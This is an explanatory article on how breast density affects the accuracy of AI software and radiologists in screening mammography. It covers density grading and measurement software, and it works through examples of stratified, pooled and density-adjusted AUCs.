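# Breast density and the accuracy of AI and radiologists in reading mammograms

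## Mammography screening, breast density and measures of accuracy

Breast density is the share of the breast made up of fibroglandular tissue, which consists of the fibrous tissue that holds the breast in place and the glandular tissue that makes milk. The rest is mostly fat. On a mammogram, a low-dose X-ray of the breast, fat looks dark and fibroglandular tissue looks white. Tumours usually look white as well, so dense tissue can hide a cancer that would be easy to see in a fatty breast. Researchers who test how well radiologists or artificial intelligence (AI) systems read mammograms therefore often report accuracy separately by breast density. In most of these studies, accuracy falls as density rises.

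### How screening works

Screening means examining women without symptoms at regular intervals to find cancers early. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the routine in Germany. Each woman has two images taken of each breast, from different angles. Two radiologists read the images independently. If either sees something suspicious, both review the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, magnified views or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 42 came back for these tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were found to have breast cancer.

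Double reading is standard in European programmes, while in some other countries a single radiologist reads each mammogram. The second opinion changes a fair number of decisions. In the English data analysed in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the first reader wanted to recall 9.6% of women at their first screening. After a second reading, and a further decision where the two readers disagreed, the programme recalled 7.5%. At later screenings the figures were 3.9% and 3.0%.

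### Dense tissue as a risk and as an obstacle

Radiologists usually grade density by eye, on a four-step scale that belongs to BI-RADS, the reporting system of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The current version is in the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

- **A:** almost entirely fatty.
- **B:** scattered density, with patches of fibroglandular tissue here and there.
- **C:** heterogeneously dense, enough to hide a small mass.
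- **D:** extremely dense, so that mammography misses more cancers.

Doctors usually call breasts "dense" if they are in category C or D. According to the ACR and the Society of Breast Imaging (2024), 10% of American women are in A, 10% are in D and 80% are in B or C. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates in *Understanding Breast Density* that about half of American women over 40 have dense breasts, so the cutoff for "dense" separates the two largest categories. Software can also measure density and sort women into similar categories.

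One reason breast density matters is that women with dense breasts get breast cancer more often. Bodewes, van Asselt and colleagues (2022), in *Mammographic breast density and the risk of breast cancer*, pooled studies that had adjusted for other risk factors. They found that the odds of cancer were 2.1 times as high in density category D as in B, and 3.9 times as high as in A. The estimate depends on how density is measured. *International breast density and cancer risk assessment workshop* cites a four- to sixfold risk for the quarter of women with the largest volume of dense tissue, compared with the quarter with the smallest.

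The other reason is masking, in which dense tissue hides a cancer because it looks like the cancer or lies over it in the image. Dense breast tissue both raises the risk of cancer and makes cancer harder to see, and the letter that American clinics must now send after every mammogram mentions both effects. They are separate effects, since a tissue could in principle raise the risk of cancer and still be easy to see through.

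Both effects appear in a British cohort. In *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, Payne, Hickman and colleagues (2024) followed 49,948 women aged 50 to 70. Software had sorted the women's breasts into four density categories modelled on BI-RADS. The total number of cancers was 12.2 per 1,000 women in category B and 16.1 in category D. The number found by screening did not rise (9.0 per 1,000 in B and 8.3 in D), while the number missed by screening and found later rose from 3.2 to 7.9. These rates are rough because category D had only 78 cancers. Women in category D were also more than three years younger on average than those in B, which probably makes the difference in risk look smaller than it is.

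### Counting right and wrong decisions

Scaled down to 1,000 women and rounded, the whole British cohort looks like this:

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| No breast cancer | 37 | 951 | 988 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The 8 are *screen-detected cancers*, found by further tests after the programme recalled the women. The 4 are *interval cancers*, diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. The 37 are false positives, women who had the further tests but did not have cancer.

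*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom screening picks out, here 8 of 12, or 67%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it leaves alone, 951 of 988, or 96%. The *recall rate* is the share of all screened women whom the programme asks back, 45 of 1,000, or 4.5%. (Payne and colleagues report 4.6%, because they count as interval cancers a few women whom the programme recalled and cleared, and who received a diagnosis later.)

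The figures these definitions yield depend partly on choices in study design, such as the length of follow-up. British women are screened every three years, and half of the interval cancers in the cohort appeared more than two years after the mammogram. If the researchers had stopped counting at two years, sensitivity would have been 80% instead of 67%, with the same images and readers. Some of those late cancers may not have existed at the time of the mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies in which only 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

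The other choice is how readily to recall women. In MASAI, the Swedish trial run by Lång and colleagues, radiologists working without AI recalled 2.0% of women, less than half the British rate. A reader who recalls women more readily will catch more cancers but will also recall more women without cancer. A group of readers with higher sensitivity than another may therefore be better at telling cancer from normal tissue, or may just be recalling more women.

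### The ROC curve and the AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a way to pull those two explanations apart. It needs a graded score for each mammogram in place of a yes or no. Suppose a reader scores six women from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. The three who have cancer get 92, 71 and 35. The three who do not get 64, 48 and 12. The reader could now set the threshold for recall at any of these scores:

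| Recall at this score or above | Sensitivity | False positive rate (1 − specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 71 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 64 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 48 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 35 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, starting in the bottom left corner, where the reader recalls nobody. As the threshold drops, each additional woman recalled moves the curve up if she has cancer and right if she doesn't. The area under the curve (AUC) consists of three strips, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1, which gives a total area of 7/9, or 0.78.

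Counting pairs gives the same number. Three women with cancer and three without make nine possible pairs, and a pair is in the right order when the woman with cancer has the higher score. The women with cancer who scored 92 and 71 scored higher than all three cancer-free women, which gives six pairs in the right order. The one who scored 35 scored higher than only the cancer-free woman who scored 12, which gives one more. Seven of nine is 0.78. The two calculations must agree because each strip belongs to one cancer-free woman and its height is the share of cancers that score above her, so adding up the strips counts the correctly ordered pairs.

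So the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Ties count as half. If S₁ is the score of a mammogram with cancer and S₀ the score of one without,

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what coin-tossing would achieve.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold, since comparing pairs does not involve one. It also does not depend on how common cancer is. If we replace each of the three cancer-free women in the example with a hundred copies of her, 700 of 900 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC stays at 0.78. But the share of recalled women who have cancer changes a great deal. At a threshold of 64, it falls from two of three to two of 102. The AUC is therefore convenient for comparing density categories, in which cancer is not equally common.

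The AUC averages performance over all false positive rates, but screening programmes work with rates of only a few per cent, at the left edge of the ROC graph. Two readers can therefore have the same AUC and perform differently at the thresholds a programme would use.

In everyday screening, radiologists usually record only a recall decision, which gives a single operating point rather than an ROC curve. Calculating their AUC requires finer ratings. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, radiologists scored 40,829 readings on a scale from −100 to 100. Scores for mammograms without cancer clustered heavily on the negative side and scores for those with cancer tended to be positive, but both groups had scores across the entire scale. The more the two distributions overlap, the lower the AUC.

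### What AI software adds

AI systems for mammography routinely produce a suspicion score. Transpara, the commercial system in the MASAI trial, scores each examination from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of all examinations receive each score. It also marks suspicious spots on the images with the highest scores. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the same version in which examinations with a score of 10 included 87 to 90% of the screen-detected cancers but only 45% of the interval cancers.

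Programmes use such scores in several ways, including as a second opinion. In the German study, the software raised an alert only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious, and only if its own score was very high. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Eisemann and colleagues count 204 cancers found this way.

AI can also serve as an independent reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

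A third use is triage, in which the score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

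All of these results describe radiologists working with software. An AUC for an AI system usually describes *standalone AI*, meaning the AI's score without a radiologist's decision. Good results from radiologists using the software do not show how well the score alone separates cancers from normal tissue in a given type of breast.

The patient-education group DenseBreast-info states in *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* (2026) that density does not adversely affect cancer detection by AI, but the same page lists overlapping dense tissue, which can obscure cancers, among the main reasons AI misses them. Gommers and colleagues found that the benefit of AI support was consistent across density categories, but a similar gain in every category does not narrow the gap between them. That gap is large for radiologists without AI, whose sensitivity in the British cohort was 75% in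 category A and 51% in category D.

Accuracy falls, then, as density rises. What causes the fall, and what does it mean for the women whose breasts are dense?

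## How breast density is measured and divided into categories

Researchers must sort women into density categories to compare accuracy across them. A radiologist can grade each mammogram by eye. Software can measure the share of the image that dense tissue covers, or estimate the share of the breast's volume that it fills. These methods all put very fatty breasts near one end of the scale and very dense ones near the other, but they often put the same woman in different categories. An accuracy figure for "extremely dense breasts" therefore depends partly on how the study measured density.

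### Grading by eye

BI-RADS defines its density categories in words, without percentage cutoffs, so a radiologist choosing between B and C has to judge whether the white tissue could hide a small mass. Japan's guideline has the same four grades but separates them at 10, 50 and 80%, according to *The Usefulness of the Breast Density Assessment Application Used by Breast Radiologists*. Those percentages refer only to the part of the breast where glandular tissue probably lies, so they are not comparable with percentages of the whole breast.

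Radiologists apply the verbal definitions differently. In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, three radiologists graded the same 992 women. One put 5.5% of them in category D, another 12.2% and the third 17.9%. Each radiologist also graded 250 of the women a second time, and gave the same grade in 63 to 85% of cases. Their first and second grades agreed on whether the breasts were dense (C or D) or not (A or B) in 86 to 96% of cases.

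Radiologists also agree more closely with each other on the simpler question of whether breasts are dense. In *Breast Density Evaluation According to BI-RADS 5th Edition on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, three radiologists classified 38.8%, 41.9% and 45.6% of the same 1,075 women as having dense breasts.

In everyday practice, radiologists differ widely in how often they call breasts dense. *Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* reviews a study of 83 radiologists in three American health networks, who called between 6.3% and 84.5% of their mammograms dense. They read different women's mammograms, so some of that range may reflect real differences in density. Comparing two gradings of the same woman is a better test. Among women graded twice, on average 1.2 years apart, 10% switched between dense and non-dense when the same radiologist did both gradings, and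 17.2% switched when a different radiologist did the second. Breast density can change over a year, but that change doesn't depend on who reads the mammogram, so the extra seven or so percentage points probably come from differences between radiologists.

### Measuring area with Libra

Researchers usually prefer a percentage to a grade. The established way to get one is Cumulus, a semi-manual program in which a trained reader sets a brightness threshold on each image to separate dense tissue from fat. That is slow work for a study of thousands of women. Libra, short for Laboratory for Individualized Breast Radiodensity Assessment, is a free program from the University of Pennsylvania that does the job without a reader, in about 6 to 10 seconds per image. *Estimation of breast percent density*, the 2012 paper that introduced the method, describes these steps:

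1. Libra finds the breast. A brightness threshold separates it from the surrounding air. Images taken at an angle also show the chest muscle, which is white and would count as dense tissue if it stayed in. The program fits a straight line to the muscle's edge and removes what lies behind it.
2. It groups the remaining pixels by brightness, using a method called adaptive fuzzy c-means. Each group has a central brightness, and each pixel belongs partly to every group, more so to those with nearby centres. Suppose the centres are 20, 50 and 80. Under the usual formula, in which membership falls with the square of the distance, a pixel of brightness 60 belongs 76% to the middle group, 19% to the brightest and 5% to the darkest. The program moves each centre to the weighted average of its pixels and repeats the calculation until the centres settle. "Adaptive" means that the number of groups depends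 on the image.
3. It sorts the groups into dense and fatty. A support vector machine does this, a type of classifier that learns from labelled examples where the boundary between two classes runs.
4. It adds up the dense groups and divides:

percent density = 100 × dense area / total breast area.

The University of Pennsylvania's manual, *Laboratory for Individualized Breast Radiodensity Assessment*, includes a sample image with a breast area of 142.18 cm² and a dense area of 31.40 cm². Dividing the dense area by the breast area gives a percent density of 22.1%.

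The result depends on the kind of image. A digital mammography machine first records a raw image, and the manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast to make the processed image that radiologists look at. Libra accepts both raw and processed images. Its developers validated it on images from GE and Hologic machines, with a separately trained classifier for each combination of manufacturer and image type. For other manufacturers' images, Libra uses the Hologic classifiers, and the manual reports acceptable results on raw Siemens images.

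### How well Libra agrees with human readers

The original test compared Libra with a radiologist's estimates for 81 women. The correlation was 0.85 on raw images and 0.89 on processed ones, where 1 means that the two measures rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Larger studies comparing Libra with Cumulus found somewhat lower correlations. Habel, Alexeeff and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of fully automated mammographic density measures using LIBRA*, used processed images from 21,150 women and found a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.97 for the area of fatty tissue but 0.69 for the area of dense tissue, which is harder to outline. *Evaluation of LIBRA Software for Fully Automated Mammographic Density Assessment* (2020) reported correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 for percent density.

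Measurements with a correlation of that size still place many women in different density groups. Busana, Eng and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of type of full-field digital image on mammographic density assessment*, divided British women into fifths by density, using images from GE machines. Libra and Cumulus put 45 to 47% of the women in the same fifth, compared with 20% expected by chance. Libra's results for the raw and processed versions of the same mammograms agreed little better, with 47% of women in the same fifth and 36% at least two fifths apart. The study used Libra version 1.0.3, and the next version improved the outlining of the breast, so current results may be better.

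Libra's estimates can also be too high or too low on average. *Area-based breast percentage density estimation in mammograms using weight-adaptive multitask learning* reports an average density of 14.3% from Libra and 9.4% from radiologists. In other data, Libra's estimates were slightly lower than the human reader's.

Those other data come from *Deep-LIBRA* (Haji Maghsoudi, Gastounioti and colleagues, 2020), which rebuilt the program. Two neural networks replace the brightness threshold and the straight line, which cannot follow the edge of the chest muscle where it curves. Deep-LIBRA then divides the image into small patches of similar brightness and measures each patch's texture as well as its brightness. Three support vector machines vote on whether each patch is dense.

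The developers tested Deep-LIBRA on 1,592 women from the Mayo Clinic whose mammograms had not been used to train it. Its correlation with an expert's Cumulus readings was 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the original Libra. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because Deep-LIBRA was trained on Cumulus readings of other Mayo Clinic mammograms and a single expert supplied the standard. The program may have learned to reproduce that expert's way of reading as well as to measure density in general. The developers also trained it only on raw images from Hologic machines. Many archives keep only processed images, which limits its use in studies of past screening.

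### Measuring volume

A mammogram is a flat picture of a compressed breast, and each pixel reflects all the tissue that the X-rays passed through at that point. Libra counts a pixel as either dense or fatty. Volumetric software estimates how thick the layer of dense tissue is at each pixel. Keller, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preliminary evaluation of the publicly available Laboratory for Breast Radiodensity Assessment (LIBRA)*, explain that it works this out from the physics of the exposure, such as the energy of the X-rays, the dose and how strongly each type of tissue absorbs them. Adding up the pixels gives a dense volume, and

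volumetric density = 100 × dense volume / total breast volume.

Volumetric density is much lower than percent density. If a breast is compressed to an even 5 cm and dense tissue is visible over 40% of the image, its percent density is 40%. If that tissue is on average 1.5 cm thick where it appears, it fills 30% of the depth over 40% of the area, so the volumetric density is 12%. Among the 318 women without cancer whom Keller and colleagues measured, average percent density was 27.1% with Libra, and average volumetric density was 11.6% with Quantra, a program from Hologic.

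Volpara is another widely used volumetric program, and Transpara, the AI system from the MASAI trial, also estimates volumetric density. Habel and colleagues point out that Volpara and Quantra need raw images to do this. Clinics do not routinely keep raw images, which is one reason to use Libra for studies of old mammograms.

Haji Maghsoudi and colleagues applied several methods to the same Mayo Clinic women. The medians here are for the 1,178 without cancer:

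| Method | Median density | Correlation with Cumulus |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulus | 12.4% | – |
| Deep-LIBRA | 11.5% | 0.90 |
| Libra | 10.8% | 0.76 |
| Volpara, by volume | 6.0% | 0.91 |
| Volpara, by area | 48.0% | 0.89 |

Volpara's two figures differ by a factor of eight, but both put the women in nearly the same order as the expert did. A density of 10% could be low, typical or high, depending on how it was measured.

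### Turning percentages into categories

Libra gives density as a percentage rather than a BI-RADS letter, so anyone who wants categories must choose the cutoffs. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, did this for CSAW-CC, a public set of Swedish screening mammograms that comes with Libra's estimates. The team, led from the FDA, chose cutoffs of 7.5, 22 and 46% to make groups about the same size as the BI-RADS categories usually are. The groups contained 10.5, 40.5, 40 and 9% of the patients, which is close to the BI-RADS shares among American women.

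Volpara's cuts are lower because it measures volume:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libra, percent density | under 7.5% | 7.5–22% | 22–46% | over 46% |
| Volpara, volumetric density | under 3.5% | 3.5–7.5% | 7.5–15.5% | over 15.5% |

The sample image with a percent density of 22.1% falls just inside category C. If Libra had found 0.13 cm² less dense tissue, the area of a square about 3.5 mm on each side, the same breast would be in category B. Of the five sample images with reference values in Libra's manual, three are within one percentage point of a cutoff between categories.

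Matching the shares makes the categories the right size, but it does not put the right women in them. *Comparison of percent density from raw and processed full-field digital mammography data* gives a clear example. The researchers measured 360 women on both raw and processed images, and divided them into four groups by each measurement:

| | Processed: group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
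|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw: group 1** | 52 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 71 |
| **Group 2** | 19 | 51 | 21 | 3 | 94 |
| **Group 3** | 3 | 28 | 40 | 21 | 92 |
| **Group 4** | 1 | 2 | 26 | 74 | 103 |
| **Total** | 75 | 97 | 89 | 99 | 360 |

The two measurements put nearly the same number of women in each group, with 71 and 75 in the lowest and 103 and 99 in the highest. But only 217 women, or 60%, are in the same group by both measurements. The totals are still close because about as many women moved into each group as out of it.

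Software and radiologists can also place the same mammogram in different density categories. *Measuring mammographic density* compared radiologists' BI-RADS grades with the software's volumetric categories in a screening trial in Malmö, Sweden. Radiologists agreed with each other on 80.9% of examinations, while the software's category matched the radiologists' grade on 57.1%.

Cuts that give the right shares in one population may also fail in another. Three quarters of the cancer-free Mayo Clinic women had a Libra density of 16% or less. The 22% cut would therefore put fewer than a quarter of them in C or D, compared with 49% of the Swedish patients. Radiologists had put 37% of the Mayo Clinic women in those categories, so the Swedish cuts would label some women non-dense even though radiologists had called them dense.

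In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, Kwon, Chang and colleagues (2024) had density grades from both radiologists and software for 89,855 women. Lunit's software rates density from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 9 and 10 as category D (extremely dense). Radiologists put 41.6% of the women in D and the software put 18.5% there, so radiologists placed at least 20,700 women in D whom the software did not. The two methods were much closer on how many women had dense breasts (C or D), at 87.1% and 80.8%, so most of the disagreement was over the line between C and D.

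Averages over many studies can hide this sort of disagreement. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density*, pooled 13 studies of Volpara. On average, the software classified 3 percentage points more mammograms as dense than radiologists did, a difference that could be due to chance. But results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The average also compares only the total share of mammograms classified as dense, so it doesn't show how many women were classified as dense by one method but not the other.

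### Differences between machines and between breasts

The make of the machine can also affect the density category. In Norwegian screening, 3.3% of examinations on Siemens machines fell in the top density group, compared with 6.7% on Hologic machines. Some of the gap could reflect real differences between the women, but a twofold difference is large enough to suspect the equipment. If a study pools the two makes, Hologic images will be overrepresented in its top density group, and any difference in how well the AI reads them will look like an effect of density.

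One proposed correction uses vendor-specific percentiles. Researchers rank the examinations separately for each manufacturer and cut each ranking at the same points. For example, the top group might contain the densest 5% from Siemens machines and the densest 5% from Hologic machines. This works well if the manufacturers' machines are used on similar groups of women. If the Hologic machines are in clinics with younger patients, who tend to have denser breasts, the correction removes a real difference along with the artificial one. It also cannot correct errors in how women are ranked within a single manufacturer's machines.

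A woman's two breasts fell in different density categories in 18.5% of examinations in one set of screening data. A study that assigns one category to each woman needs a rule for such cases. Kwon and colleagues averaged the software's density scores over all views of both breasts. Averaging reduces random error, but a tumour is usually in one breast, and how well it is hidden depends on the tissue in that breast.

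### What grading errors do to accuracy figures

Random errors in density grading can hide part of the difference in how well an AI system finds cancers in dense and non-dense breasts. Suppose 100 women with cancer have non-dense breasts and another 100 have dense breasts. The AI finds 80 of the cancers in the non-dense breasts and 60 in the dense breasts, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a random fifth of each group is graded wrongly, the women graded non-dense include 80 who really are, with 64 cancers found, and 20 whose breasts are dense, with 12 found. The AI therefore finds 76 of 100 cancers in the women graded non-dense and 48 + 16 = 64 of 100 in those graded dense, so the measured gap is only 12 points.

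Random errors usually make the groups' results more alike because they mix the groups. They tend to affect the AUC within a density category similarly, since some of the women included belong in another category.

Grading errors distort small categories most. If 400 of 1,000 women belong in category C and 90 in D, and a tenth of each group is misgraded as the other, D loses 9 women and gains 40. About a third of the 121 women now graded D then belong in C, while category C hardly changes. So when errors are random, the accuracy reported for extremely dense breasts is probably too high.

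Errors that are linked to the AI's success or failure can do stranger things. The table continues the example with 200 cancers, and the last two rows are deliberately extreme:

| Density grading | Found in breasts graded non-dense | Found in breasts graded dense |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Random errors, 20 in each group | 76 of 100 (76%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
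| 20 women with dense breasts and missed cancers graded non-dense | 80 of 120 (67%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| 20 women with non-dense breasts and missed cancers graded dense | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

The AI found the same cancers in every row. Yet in the third row it appears to do better in dense breasts than in non-dense ones, and in the fourth the gap between the two is two and a half times its true size.

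Linked errors are a particular worry when the same software produces both the density category and the suspicion score. In the Lunit system, one neural network extracts features from the image, and separate modules turn those features into a density score and a cancer score. If the network responds weakly to white tissue in a certain kind of image, it could both underrate the density and miss the tumour, as in the third row. To guard against this, Kwon and colleagues reported results by the radiologists' density grades as well as the software's. Mastrianni and colleagues measured density with Libra and took suspicion scores from a separate, commercial system.

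Even when separate programs measure density and look for cancer, a badly exposed image can mislead both. The tumour may also be counted as dense tissue because it appears white. A large, obvious cancer can therefore raise a woman's density category, which makes accuracy in dense breasts look better than it is. In their studies of cancer risk, Busana and colleagues and Keller and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring density in the breast without cancer.

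## What an AUC within one density category measures

An AUC is calculated from pairs of women, one with breast cancer and one without. If both women in each pair come from the same density category, the AUC measures how well a reader tells cancer from normal tissue in breasts of similar density. If they can come from different categories, the AUC also depends on whether scores tend to be higher in some categories than in others, and on how many women each category contains.

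### Three ways to choose the pairs

The *stratified AUC* uses only pairs from one category. With S₁ again the score of a woman with cancer and S₀ that of a healthy woman (one without breast cancer), the AUC in category k is

AUCₖ = P(S₁ > S₀ | both women are in category k),

with ties again counting as half. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) gives the same definition for any subgroup of patients.

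The *pooled AUC* uses every possible pair. Write AUCᵢⱼ for the chance that a woman with cancer in category i scores higher than a healthy woman in category j. Let pᵢ be the share of all cancers that are in category i, and qⱼ the share of all healthy women who are in category j. Then

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ AUCᵢⱼ.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove this by counting pairs. Every pair belongs to exactly one combination of categories, and pᵢqⱼ is the share of pairs in that combination. Four density categories give 16 combinations, 12 of which pair women from different categories. If the women with cancer and the healthy women were both distributed across the categories like the patients in the Swedish CSAW-CC data, about two thirds of all pairs would be of women from different categories.

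The *density-adjusted AUC* is the average of the stratified AUCs, weighted by where the cancers are:

density-adjusted AUC = Σₖ pₖ AUCₖ.

Calculating an AUC within one density category is a special case of a method that Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, proposed for any medical test. A covariate is a characteristic, such as age or the make of the machine, that may affect the test's results. Breast density is one of their examples, because healthy women with dense breasts get more false positives.

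Janes and Pepe also describe the adjustment in terms of percentiles. The percentile of a woman with cancer is the share of healthy women in her own density category who score lower than she does. The density-adjusted AUC is the average of these percentiles over all women with cancer. Each cancer contributes one percentile, so each density category is weighted by its share of the cancers, not its share of all screened women.

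### An example with two categories

An invented example with two density categories, fatty and dense, illustrates the differences. In each category, the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1. N(2, 1) means a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

| | Healthy women | Women with cancer | Distance d | Stratified AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
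| Fatty breasts | N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | 2 | 0.921 |
| Dense breasts | N(1, 1) | N(2.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.856 |

The distance d between the two means, in standard deviations, determines the AUC. If we subtract a random healthy woman's score from the score of a random woman with cancer, the difference is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

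AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves a more general version for standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ that may differ, in which the difference in means is divided by √(σ₁² + σ₀²).

In the example, dense tissue raises the scores of healthy women by 1 and those of women with cancer by 0.5. This is a score shift, but because the rises are unequal, it also brings the two groups' score distributions closer together. Only the smaller gap between the distributions lowers the stratified AUC. If dense tissue raised every score by 1, the stratified AUC would be 0.921 in both density categories.

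The pooled AUC depends on both effects, because it includes pairs that cross categories:

| | Compared with healthy women with fatty breasts | Compared with healthy women with dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in fatty breasts | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| Cancers in dense breasts | 0.961 | 0.856 |

If half of the cancers and half of the healthy women are in each category, the four values have equal weight and the pooled AUC is 0.875. The density-adjusted AUC is 0.888. The pooled AUC is lower mainly because of the 0.760, which means that a healthy woman with dense breasts scores higher than a woman with cancer in a fatty breast almost a quarter of the time.

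The mix of women can change these figures even when the scores within each category stay the same:

| Cancers in dense breasts | Healthy women with dense breasts | Pooled AUC | Density-adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.875 | 0.888 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.894 | 0.882 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.854 | 0.895 |

In the second row, dense breasts are more common among women with cancer, as they usually are in reality. Because dense tissue also raises scores, density helps the scores separate women with cancer from those without, and the pooled AUC rises. In the third row, the pooled AUC is slightly lower than the AUC in either category, so it cannot be an average of the two.

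In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) use simulated data from two study centres to show that pooling can overstate or understate a test's accuracy. The test is equally accurate at both centres, but scores are generally higher at one of them. Pooling makes the test look better than it is at either centre if the higher-scoring centre also has a larger share of patients with the disease, and worse if the share is the same at both. Janes and Pepe give a real example of overstated accuracy in the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Older men have higher PSA levels and more prostate cancer, so part of the test's pooled accuracy comes from age.

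Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, prove that pooling lowers the ROC curve when the covariate is unrelated to the disease and each category's curve gets steadily flatter from left to right. The first row of the table meets both conditions. Outside these conditions, the pooled and adjusted curves can cross.

### Which AUC to report

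If accuracy differs between categories, the review *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends reporting the separate curves as the main result. The adjusted curve is the better choice when the covariate changes the scores but not the accuracy, because the separate curves are then all the same. Janes and Pepe add that the adjusted curve is a useful summary when a study is too small to estimate each curve precisely. Accuracy usually does change with breast density, so a density-adjusted AUC should accompany the stratified AUCs. On its own, an adjusted AUC of 0.888 could describe either the AI in the example or one with an AUC of 0.888 in both categories.

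Stratified AUCs are also incomplete, because they don't measure whether healthy women with dense breasts score higher than healthy women with fatty breasts. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing AUCs between groups can mislead for this reason. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) introduced the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to measure what stratified AUCs omit. The 0.961 and 0.760 in the example are xAUCs, and the gap of 0.20 between them is three times the gap between the stratified AUCs. The xAUC gap matters to any programme that ranks all its women on one scale and recalls those with the highest scores.

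### One threshold gives two operating points

Suppose the programme in the example recalls every woman with a score above 2:

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatty breasts | 50% | 2.3% | 0.921 |
| Dense breasts | 69% | 15.9% | 0.856 |

Sensitivity is higher in dense breasts although the AUC is lower. The AI generally gives higher scores to women with dense breasts, so it finds more of their cancers but also has seven times the rate of false positives. To bring that rate down to 2.3% in dense breasts, the programme would have to raise their threshold to 3, and sensitivity would fall to 31%. Researchers who report only sensitivity by density could therefore conclude that this AI works better in dense breasts.

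The same thing happens in real data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 AI models for chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients. In one of the hospitals studied, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 models had a statistically significant difference in false positive rates. In the median model, the group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 healthy images than the group with the fewest.

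The density-adjusted ROC curve describes a programme that sets a separate threshold for each density category so that every category has the same false positive rate. In the example, suppose that healthy women and women with cancer are each split equally between the two categories. The common threshold of 2 then produces false positives in 9.1% of healthy women and detects 60% of cancers. Thresholds of 1.34 for fatty breasts and 2.34 for dense ones would produce the same overall false positive rate and detect 66%. Sensitivity would rise from 50 to 75% in fatty breasts but fall from 69 to 56% in dense ones, and the accuracy of the scores does not determine whether that trade-off is fair.

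*A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga, 2024) points out that even if the ROC curve is the same in every category of a covariate, a study cannot ignore the covariate, because the best threshold may still differ between categories.

### Radiologists who only say yes or no

If radiologists recorded only recall decisions, a study has just one point on their ROC curve and must fill in the rest to report an AUC.

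The simplest way is to draw straight lines from the point to the bottom left and top right corners of the graph. The area underneath is then

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity)/2.

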